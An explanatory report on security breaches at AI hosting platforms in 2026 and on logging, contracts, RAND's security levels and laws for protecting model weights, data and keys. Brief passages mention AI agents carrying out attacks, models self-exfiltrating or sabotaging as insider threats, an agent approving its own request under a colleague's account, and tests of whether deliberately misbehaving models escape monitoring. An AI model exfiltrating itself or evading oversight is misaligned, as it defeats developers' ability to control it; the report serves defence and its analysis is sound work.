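Uber had set up its storage specifically for Fireworks' work and turned on alerts. According to the legal filing quoted in ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach*, no alerts fired because the intruder used valid credentials and data flows from the provider's compromised system. If the requests came from Fireworks' own machines, the source address would also have looked normal. Uber has notified 149,346 people, according to UA.News' *Uber reports data breach affecting nearly 150,000 drivers*.

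A daily limit based on the amount of work Fireworks had to do might have helped. Suppose Fireworks needed to process 2,000 new licences a day and Uber capped the Fireworks account at 5,000. Copying 149,346 records would then have taken 30 days, and the account would have hit its cap every day. Uber could also have compared each batch of reads with the jobs it had ordered.

The theft took place the day after Fireworks detected the malicious activity, and Uber cut its data connections once it heard about the activity. Fireworks might therefore have prevented the theft by calling Uber on 6 October, although it may not yet have known that the stolen credentials gave access to Uber's storage.

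Cursor had given Fireworks a key that could only read one bucket, which on paper followed the principle of least privilege. But the bucket held records of customers' sessions with coding agents, mostly from 2025, and some still contained passwords and keys. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* (2026) describes how the intruder used these to enter Cursor's other business tools. Cursor's monitoring detected the unusual activity and the company cancelled the Fireworks key, but by then the intruder had a credential for publishing software, according to TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*.

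On 29 October, the intruder used that credential to put a harmful version of a popular coding extension in Cursor's marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours and reached up to 5,000 users. At Hugging Face, too, one read of stored keys had led to control of much larger systems. Before sharing a bucket with a supplier, a developer should search it for credentials and delete old records that the supplier no longer needs, because a read-only key to the bucket can also give access to any system whose password is stored there.

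Notion had the least information of its own about the breach and depended on Fireworks, which was itself investigating. The stolen data was conversations between users and Notion's AI assistant. Fireworks had been classifying them for a feature that shows companies how their staff use AI. UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers’ chats*, summarising TechCrunch, traces the theft to the break-in at Fireworks' cloud provider.

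On 2 November, nine days after Fireworks detected that intrusion, the breach was initially thought to have affected only synthetic test data. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* (2026) reports that Fireworks warned of real customer records on 6 November and that the list of affected data was final on 8 November. Notion began notifying customers the next day. A read log can show which files somebody opened, but not whether they contain real people's conversations. To determine that, Fireworks needed an accurate inventory of the data on its development machines.

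Notion responded quickly. On the morning of 3 November, it disconnected from Fireworks and deleted everything it had stored there. It also suspended the feature. Deleting the files protected them from further theft, but a customer in this position should first save a list of the files' names, sizes and hashes. Without that list, it may be unable to match the host's log entries to the records in the files.

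The theft affected less than 1% of Notion's workspaces, and most of the records contained no author's name or workspace identifier. They did contain whatever people had typed, which could include their own names, passwords or keys.

### Why stolen AI access shows up on a bill

Many of the October intruders wanted keys to AI services. A thief can use such a key to run models at its owner's expense or sell access to others, a practice known as LLMjacking. Wiz's *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* attributes the wave to attacks by AI agents. Wiz counted nine affected platforms when it published the survey on 30 October and later added five more. Infobae notes that Wiz found neither a common flaw nor enough evidence to blame one group for every case.

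Wiz traced what happened to two companies' keys after thieves took them from one of the platforms:

| | Company A's key | Company B's key |
|---|---|---|
| First unauthorised call | Within 30 minutes of the theft | Within 30 minutes of the theft |
| Start of heavy use | Fourth day | Seven days later |
| Calls during heavy use | About 800,000 in 30 hours | About 1.7 million in 13 hours |
| Successful calls | About 90% | More than 1 million |

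In each case, the first call came from someone testing several organisations' keys at once from a home internet address. Company A's key was then used for between 14 and 120 calls a day, probably to check that it still worked.

At list prices, the heavy use of the two keys cost more than $100,000, or about 6 cents for each successful call. At that rate, 120 test calls would add only about $7 to a day's bill, and probably less, because such tests tend to be tiny. A day of heavy use at Company A would have added more than $30,000. Heavy use also takes up the key owner's quota, so the company's own requests may start to fail.

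Bills are a slow way to detect misuse. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes an attacker who made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim owing nearly $1 million. Shivam's *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* describes a CrowdStrike case in which a key's new users sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the service's rate limit slowed them down. A developer should set alerts on the number of calls, which it can count within minutes, and cap spending on each key.

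The best opportunity to catch the theft came earlier, with the test call, which a spending alert would have missed. Software running in a data centre has little reason to call from a home internet connection, so an alert on a key's first use from an unfamiliar kind of network could have fired days before the expensive traffic began.

Copying a dataset has almost none of these visible effects. The files remain where they were, every job keeps running, and the cost is small. If a cloud provider charges 9 cents for each gigabyte that leaves its network, copying 50 gigabytes costs $4.50. The dataset's owner may not see the charge, because a host usually pays for its own network traffic. The owner would have to find the theft in a log of reads, and the large cloud providers leave read logging off by default.

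LLMjacking can also draw attention away from data theft. Fireworks concluded that its intruders were criminals who wanted to sell access to AI models, but they also reached datasets. Help Net Security reports that Google's researchers described an intruder who searched a victim's databases for administrator passwords and sensitive columns. A company that discovers a huge AI bill will probably cancel the key and dispute the charge. It should then check what data the intruder could have read, because the bill won't show that.

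### What "no evidence of misuse" can mean

NVIDIA found unauthorised activity on Brev, its service for setting up AI development machines in the cloud, between 4 and 20 October. It told affected customers that the intruders might have obtained the SSH keys that Brev uses to log in to their machines. NVIDIA replaced the keys and said it had found no evidence of improper use. It did not explain how the intruders got in or say whether they reached customers' data, according to Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys*.

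How reassuring this is depends on which records NVIDIA searched. If somebody used a stolen key to log in to a customer's machine, the machine would normally record the login. NVIDIA might not have a copy of that record, and the customer might have deleted the machine, along with its logs, when a training run ended. The login could also look legitimate, because the key belonged to Brev. A customer who still had the logs could check them for logins with that key from addresses that neither Brev nor the customer's staff used.

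A short calculation shows how much difference the records make. Let p be the probability, before anyone investigates, that misuse took place, and let d be the probability that the investigation would find evidence of it if it had. If investigators find nothing, the probability of misuse becomes:

p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd)

Suppose p is 50%. With complete logs and a careful search, d might be 95%, and finding nothing would reduce the probability of misuse to about 5%. If the logs cover so little that d is 10%, it falls only to 47%. With no logs at all, d is zero and the probability stays at 50%. (The formula assumes that investigators never mistake harmless activity for misuse.)

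The value of d depends on what the thief took as well as on the logs. The service that issued a stolen key can record each use of it. But training a model on a copied dataset happens on the thief's own computers, where the victim has no logs. "No evidence of misuse" therefore means very little for copied data, and an owner should ask for evidence about access instead.

For example, in November 2025 an intruder exported a dataset of OpenAI users' information, including names and email addresses, from Mixpanel, a web analytics supplier (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI said it had no evidence of misuse, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Confirms Mixpanel Breach Exposed Names, Emails Of Some API Users* (2025), but it sensibly warned users anyway. The most likely misuse was deceptive email to the people on the list, which would leave no trace at OpenAI or Mixpanel.

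A statement about evidence can also go out of date. When Fireworks published its bulletin on 9 October, an intruder had already used Fireworks' credentials to copy drivers' records from Uber's storage. Fireworks may have searched all its own logs without finding this, because Uber held the log of those reads. Fireworks later found evidence of access to the datasets and models on its own systems. Some of that evidence presumably existed on 9 October, but nobody had found it or understood it yet.

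After Wiz alerted it on 30 October, Northflank, another hosting company in the survey, instead told customers to assume that intruders had obtained all their environment variables and to replace every credential, Infobae reports. Some customers then reported unauthorised use of their AI keys. The advice must have caused many people unnecessary work, but replacing a safe key does far less harm than leaving a stolen one active. The owner of a stolen dataset can't do the same, because there is no way to revoke a copy.

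A more useful notice would list the logs the company examined, the dates they covered and the kinds of access they could not show. For example, NVIDIA could have said whether it had checked the login records on customers' machines. Customers would then have known whether to check those records themselves.

### Who watches a contractor's account

Vendors may have access to a developer's models as well as its data. A report in April 2026 described unauthorised access to Anthropic's Mythos model through a vendor's environment. Someone with access to a model may be able to send it requests or copy its weights, and different logs record these two actions. In either case, the developer and the vendor each have information that the other needs.

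The developer can log every request that reaches its model, but a request from a vendor's account looks authorised. The vendor knows who is on shift, who left last week and which task each person has. If the vendor's staff share one account, only the vendor's login records can show who was using it, but the vendor may not know which models the account has been calling. Each company can easily assume that the other is monitoring the account.

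The developer should take the main responsibility, because it controls the model and has the most to lose from misuse. It can give each contractor a separate credential that expires with the assignment, and require the vendor to report departures the same day. The vendor should have to keep its login records and answer questions about them quickly, at any hour, because a credential alone may not show who is using it. Uber, for example, could not tell from the credential that somebody other than Fireworks was using its storage.

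The same applies to a host's own staff. Cybernews reports that the credentials used in the early October intrusion belonged to a Fireworks employee. To a customer, that employee is in effect a contractor it did not choose and probably cannot name.

### What to put in the contract

A contract can require more than the law does, and it can give the customer rights over logs that it doesn't hold. These clauses would address the gaps in the October cases:

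| Subject | What the host should promise |
|---|---|
| Access logs | A record of every read of the customer's files and stored keys, including reads by the host's own staff and software, with a copy in storage that the customer controls |
| Retention | At least six months, and longer for any entries that may concern a suspected intrusion |
| Alerts | A warning to the customer when anyone reads its data outside a job it started, exports an unusual amount or creates a new credential that can reach the data |
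| First notice | A message within 24 hours of suspecting unauthorised access, even if the host doesn't yet know what the intruder took |
| Later notices | Updates on fixed dates, with the names of affected files as soon as the host has them |
| Inventory | A list of every system that holds the customer's data, including development machines, and a date for deleting each copy |
| Subcontractors | The same logs and notice periods from the host's cloud provider |

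After the theft of US government email, the Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud providers keep logs for at least six months. A customer with valuable models may want them kept longer.

The notice period matters a great deal. Fireworks told its customers about the credential theft within about three days, which would satisfy a 72-hour clause, but the theft from Uber happened on the second day. Even a 24-hour clause might have been too slow. Trend Micro, analysing another 2026 breach, at the web-hosting company Vercel, also calls the delay between detecting a problem and telling customers a critical risk.

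Hosts have reasonable objections to such short deadlines. Many early suspicions turn out to be wrong, and customers who receive warnings every week will stop reading them. A public warning can also alert the intruder. The clause could require a private message to a named security contact and let the host say that it has not confirmed anything. The customer could then pause a data connection for a few hours, which usually causes little disruption.

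A host may serve many customers from the same machines, so sharing an unfiltered log could reveal one customer's file names to another. The host has to separate the entries by customer first, which is much easier if it designed its logging that way. A customer can test the arrangement in advance by asking the host's support staff to open a harmless file and then looking for that read in its own copy of the log.

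A large customer such as Uber can negotiate terms like these. Most of a host's thousands of customers will have to accept its standard contract, but they can limit the damage from a breach by sending only the data a job needs, using short-lived keys, restricting which addresses can use each key and setting a spending cap. After a breach, they need to cancel their keys with the companies that issued them, because deleting a key from the host's settings does not stop it from working. Fireworks gave its customers this advice.

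They can also store a decoy credential with the host that looks like a key to an AI service. Any attempt to use it would suggest that somebody had read the customer's stored keys. The thieves in both of Wiz's cases tested the keys within 30 minutes. If they had also taken a decoy and tested it as quickly, its owner could have learned of the theft within an hour, without waiting for the host to notice.

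## What security frameworks and laws require

A contract protects only the customer that negotiated it. Official rules apply to more companies but let developers choose many of their own controls. The most specific advice on logging is in voluntary guidance, and most of that advice concerns model weights. Training data, code and keys get less protection, although intruders took at least one of these in most of the incidents above.

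### RAND's five levels for weights

RAND (2024) describes five levels of security, each meant to stop a more capable class of attacker. The levels are cumulative, so a developer at Level 3 should also have everything in Levels 1 and 2.

| Level and attacker | Where the weights are | Who can use them | Logging and monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: amateurs | Mostly in cloud data centres, with basic encryption | Relevant groups of staff | A log of which account opened the weights, and when |
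| 2: professionals looking for easy targets | Only on servers, never on laptops | Relevant staff with hardware security keys | A record of every sensitive interaction, and searches for stray copies |
| 3: criminal groups and insiders | In a few central places, on dedicated machines | Approved staff, through software that makes copying hard | Automated anomaly detection, human review of a sample, and decoys |
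| 4: most operations by leading state hackers | On physically separate systems with a hardware cap on output | Approved staff, through special-purpose hardware | Logs that hardware protects from editing, and an alert for any unfamiliar behaviour |
| 5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | On an isolated network or in purpose-built, tamper-proof devices | Approved staff, never alone | No new logging, but frequent inspections of every device |

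Level 1's log needs to include only the account and the time. Without byte counts, a reviewer could not tell a full copy of a checkpoint from a quick format check.

At RAND's Level 2, the record covers direct access to the weights, code that can reach them, and settings that affect the system's security. The record is kept in storage that allows new entries but no edits. RAND does not expect Level 2 to stop insiders, and calls them one of the biggest risks for a developer that has reached that level.

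At Level 3, most authorised staff cannot read the weights directly, because anyone who can read a file can copy it. Instead, they use software that returns the model's answers or other limited results. RAND suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code on the weights under an output cap, 50 access the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 make copies. It also recommends leaving a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee can use, although many experts consider such decoys ineffective.

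Level 4 reverses the usual approach to detection by having the developer list a small set of well-understood behaviours. Anything else raises an alert until somebody explains it. The State Department's list of normal mail programs worked in a similar way. The approach suits weights that few programs use, but RAND doubts that a developer could apply it to all its systems. In 2024, RAND said that Level 5 was not yet achievable.

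### What the levels leave out

RAND limited its report to weights, reasoning that training data often comes from public sources or commercial suppliers, and that too many people need to know a model's design for a developer to restrict it as tightly as the weights. Level 1 includes access controls for code and the main data store, but an access log only for the weights. Level 2 extends the log to code that can reach the weights. Neither level specifically includes a log of who reads private training data.

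Level 2 calls for storing the encryption keys that protect the weights in a key management system, and Level 3 calls for keeping them on dedicated machines. These rules would not cover a key to a bucket of customers' conversations.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later extended the levels to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. These insights are valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. The insights are also easy to pass on, sometimes in a short conversation, which a cap on outgoing data would not stop.

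The main defence is to divide research into compartments and limit how many people know the contents of more than one. At Level 2 this is an informal habit of sharing sensitive work only with the teams that need it. At Level 3 the developer labels documents by sensitivity, lists each compartment's members and monitors information passing between compartments. It also uses software that learns employees' habits and software that looks for sensitive files leaving the company. Level 4 adds compulsory holidays, because irregularities may come to light while the person who usually does the work is away.

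These measures add to those for weights, and a developer can aim for a different level for each, such as Level 4 for weights and Level 2 for insights. The experts judged that even amateurs could exploit exposed credentials and incorrect settings, so the basic measures matter whichever level a developer aims for.

A newer risk is that an AI assistant that can search all of a company's code will reveal one compartment's work to someone in another. The code repository's log would show that the assistant read the file, but an investigator would need the assistant's own records to learn who received the answer.

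### Four access controls and the traces they leave

Access controls can stop some misuse, and they also create records that an investigator can compare with the storage log.

**Short-lived credentials** limit the damage from a key left in a public repository or an old backup. A training job proves its identity to a token service, which issues a token that expires after, say, an hour. If the job is still running then, it requests another. With such a limit, Microsoft's exposed link would have stopped working the same day.

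Short token lifetimes protect much less against an intruder who controls the job's machine and can request new tokens, but the token service logs each request. If the job scheduler shows that a job finished at midnight and its identity requests a token at 2 a.m., something is wrong. Attempts to use an expired token are also worth investigating, though they are visible only if the storage system logs refused requests.

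Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend just-in-time access, granted for one task at a time, starting at Level 3. Engineers have no permanent permission to read checkpoints. For example, an engineer who needs run 17 requests access, explains why, and gets permission to read that folder for four hours. A thief who steals her password overnight also has to request access, and someone may question the request.

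The request records the stated purpose of the access, which a storage log lacks. If the engineer asked to check a file format and then read the entire checkpoint, an analyst can see the mismatch. The control cannot stop her from copying files that her task requires.

**Two-person approval.** The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists as a core principle that some operations should require two or more administrators. One person makes the request, another reviews it, and the system acts only when both have approved. RAND applies this at Level 3 to changes in sensitive code. Copying the full weights also requires several approvers, including a senior executive such as the head of security.

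Requiring a second person's approval stops a dishonest employee or an intruder with one stolen account from acting alone, but it doesn't stop an intruder who controls two accounts. Level 4 therefore adds a delay of at least 24 hours before changes to the code that controls access to the weights, so that other staff have time to object. Each approver should also have to use a hardware key, because otherwise an AI agent running under a colleague's account might approve its own request.

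The approval record shows who made the request, who approved it, and when each acted. If one manager approves dozens of requests within seconds of receiving them, the second check probably isn't working. RAND also warns against emergency overrides and other routes around the approval system. Any developer that keeps such a route should set an alert for its use.

**Limits on outgoing data.** A gateway counts the bytes each identity sends out and blocks further transfers once that identity reaches its quota. This can stop a bulk copy even if a thief has passed every other control by appearing to be a legitimate user.

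RAND gives the example of a cap of 1 gigabyte a month for each approved researcher, with at most 50 accounts. One researcher would need 2,500 months, or about 208 years, to remove the 2.5-terabyte checkpoint from the earlier example, compared with about half an hour without a cap. An intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need 50 months. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief needs only a tenth of the file size or less, because a compressed or partial copy may still work well. At a tenth, the 50 accounts could send out enough in five months.

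Individual quotas therefore need a total limit too. RAND suggests keeping total output below 1% of the weights' size per year, or 25 gigabytes for this checkpoint. Two researchers using their full quotas would almost reach that limit.

The gateway's running totals can also reveal slow theft, such as an account that uses its whole quota every month for work that should need little of it. But a cap cannot protect a signing key or a short design document, which are too small to reach it. The cap also needs exemptions for bulk transfers such as scheduled backups of checkpoints to cloud storage, and a thief would try to use an exempt account.

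### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to secure them adequately. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives them one way to comply, but they may choose another, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission is due to start enforcing them a year later.

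Developers that sign the code must keep a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, encrypt the weights, and set alerts for copying to devices that the company does not manage. They must limit access to the people and software that need it and check this at least every six months, so an unnecessary permission could last for almost half a year.

Developers must also protect against insider threats, which under the code include "(self-)exfiltration or sabotage carried out by models". AI agents therefore count as possible insiders, like employees. The listed measures include background checks, staff training and isolated environments for models.

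The code's list of security measures doesn't mention access logs. Developers must install intrusion-detection tools on all their networks and devices and have a team to respond to alerts. These measures would normally produce some records, but developers could meet the requirements without logging every read of a checkpoint. The table compares the code's more specific measures with RAND's.

| Asset | RAND's levels for weights | EU code |
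|---|---|---|
| Unreleased weights | Access log from Level 1, with stricter storage at each level | Register of copies, encryption and alerts on copying to unmanaged devices |
| Training data | Restricted access to the main data store | Checks for tampering |
| Code | Restricted access, with logging for code that can reach the weights | Security review of software that can reach the weights |
| Keys | Special protection for keys that protect the weights | Secure storage for keys that encrypt the weights |

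The code requires developers to keep documentation of serious incidents for at least five years, but it sets no minimum retention period for the access logs that might reveal an incident. A developer that deletes its logs after 30 days may never discover an incident that it would have had to document.

The reporting deadlines have a similar weakness. A developer must report a serious security breach, including theft of weights, within five days of learning that its model was involved. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. A developer that never reads its logs may not learn of the theft, and the five-day period does not start until it does.

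Developers can replace a listed measure with an alternative that achieves the same objective, but they must justify this to the EU's AI Office. They must also describe how closely their security matches relevant standards or guidance. The code gives RAND's report as an example, which gives RAND's voluntary levels some official influence.

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is also voluntary. It is meant to help create a global standard with baseline security requirements.

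### American laws and federal retention rules

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes it as the first state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. The framework must include a security item, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) summarises as practices to protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The item therefore covers insiders, but it does not mention logs, training data or keys.

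The California Legislature's findings in *California SB 53* (2025) list greater transparency as a purpose of the law. New York's RAISE Act has substantially the same text. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that the two laws require developers to follow their own plans but set no minimum standard for those plans. A developer that promised to keep access logs for 30 days could apparently comply by keeping them for 30 days.

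SB 53 also gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in immediate danger of death or serious injury. As in the EU, reporting depends on the developer detecting the incident.

Federal agencies have had a much firmer rule on retention. At the time of the 2023 email theft, they had to keep Microsoft audit logs for 30 months. The same requirement for AI developers' access logs would comfortably cover a case like Ding's, though not events that the company never logged.

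RAND's Level 3 includes the measures in SP 800-171, which the US standards institute NIST publishes for contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified government information. RAND uses these measures as a benchmark for protecting model weights, but not every AI developer is legally required to follow them.

### What developers disclose and who can check it

In a February 2026 risk report quoted by Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic put sophisticated insiders outside the scope of ASL-3, one of its security standards. It wrote that "defending against such actors requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Delaney and colleagues give someone working with a foreign intelligence service as an example of such an insider.

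The same report describes training models to misbehave and then testing whether Anthropic's monitoring detects them. Such a test is more informative than a list of security tools, especially if the company publishes how many models escaped detection.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also described some of their access controls, but outsiders cannot tell from these descriptions how many people could copy a checkpoint today or how quickly anyone would notice.

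Delaney and colleagues propose more specific reporting. A developer would state roughly how many employees and contractors have each type of access, including access to the weights of retired but still capable models. It would report whether it logs all use of its internal models and whether it looks for anomalies, along with any breaches, staff violations of security rules and the results of tests that simulate a malicious insider. If it uses AI software to monitor other AI systems, it would give the software's detection and false-alarm rates. OpenAI did not publish a false-alarm rate for its new monitoring.

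One recommendation is to give most of the insider information to regulators in confidence, because a public account of the defences could help a thief. This is reasonable for details such as alert thresholds, but less convincing for a rough count of people with access, which would be of little use to an intruder and would help the public judge a company's claims.

The EU has a similar arrangement, in which the AI Office normally receives the full report and the public gets a summary without details that could weaken security. The EU code calls for independent security reviews where a developer's own expertise is inadequate, so a developer that considers itself expert may face less outside scrutiny. RAND goes further at Level 3, where outside testers get employee credentials and the system's design and code.

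Such testers could check a claim about monitoring directly. One could use an ordinary researcher's account to copy a harmless file that looks like a checkpoint, without a valid reason, and time how long it takes someone to ask about it. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that reporting works only if regulators can assess what they receive.

### What closer monitoring costs

Security staff have a good case for logging every read of the model weights, because the entries take few resources to record and nobody can recreate a missing one later.

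Reviewing every entry costs far more. Suppose 100 people each have 20 sensitive interactions a day, and a reviewer needs three minutes for each one. Reviewing all 2,000 would take 100 hours a day, the work of about 13 people. Reviewing a random 5% would take five hours. If a theft involved only one interaction, the reviewer would have a 5% chance of seeing it. If it took 20, the chance of seeing at least one would be:

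1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Random review is better at catching slow, repeated copying than a single large transfer, which a volume alert or output cap should catch. RAND combines sampling with automated detection. Even with that automation, Level 3 calls for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of all staff, whichever is larger, so a developer with 2,000 employees would need 100 people on the team.

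RAND acknowledges that a security review before each sensitive action may cause significant delay for researchers. Many existing workflows would also break Level 3's rules because they need full access to the weights. These include popular software for interpretability research, which studies how models work internally. Some of that research is meant to make models safer, so blocking it could also reduce safety. Researchers could do it on an isolated network, but RAND says this is expensive and hard to scale.

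RAND's experts argued most heatedly about output caps. Some thought caps were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that experts on algorithmic insights mostly agreed that strong security was necessary and costly, but disagreed on when it was worth it. At the highest security level, staff could face travel restrictions, a ban on remote work and even housing on site. Closer monitoring intrudes on employees' privacy even at much lower levels.

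Developers can avoid some of this conflict by requiring human approval selectively. A nightly evaluation that always reads the same checkpoint could have standing approval for that read alone, while a full copy to a new destination would need approval from two people. RAND also argues that copy-resistant software eases the conflict, because developers can let more researchers use the weights if fewer of them can copy the weights elsewhere.

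### One store or several

The case for centralising is strongest when a developer has several copies of the same model. Suppose it keeps full copies in five places, and each has an independent 2% chance of a breach in a year. The chance that a thief can get the model from at least one of them is:

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

With a single copy, the chance is 2%, and the security team has only one store to monitor.

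The result changes if each of the five stores holds a different fifth of the developer's data and code. The expected loss is then 5 × 2% × ⅕, or 2% of the material a year. If the developer moves everything into one store with the same 2% chance of a breach, the expected loss is still 2%, but a single breach now exposes everything. Centralising reduces the expected loss only if the combined store is harder to breach or its staff stop thefts sooner.

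It may well be both, because a security team can protect one system more thoroughly than five. But the worst case is still worse with one system, particularly for keys. At Hugging Face, the agents obtained 136 keys by reading one stored object once.

A developer can get much of the benefit without that risk by centralising its logs and security rules while dividing access to the data. Each project could have its own bucket, keys and short list of users, and every bucket could send its log to the same monitoring team. An intruder who stole one project's key would get only that project's files, and the team could still see if the same machine tried to access several buckets. These divisions would not stop someone who controlled the accounts that administer all the buckets, so those accounts need the strictest approval rules and the closest monitoring.
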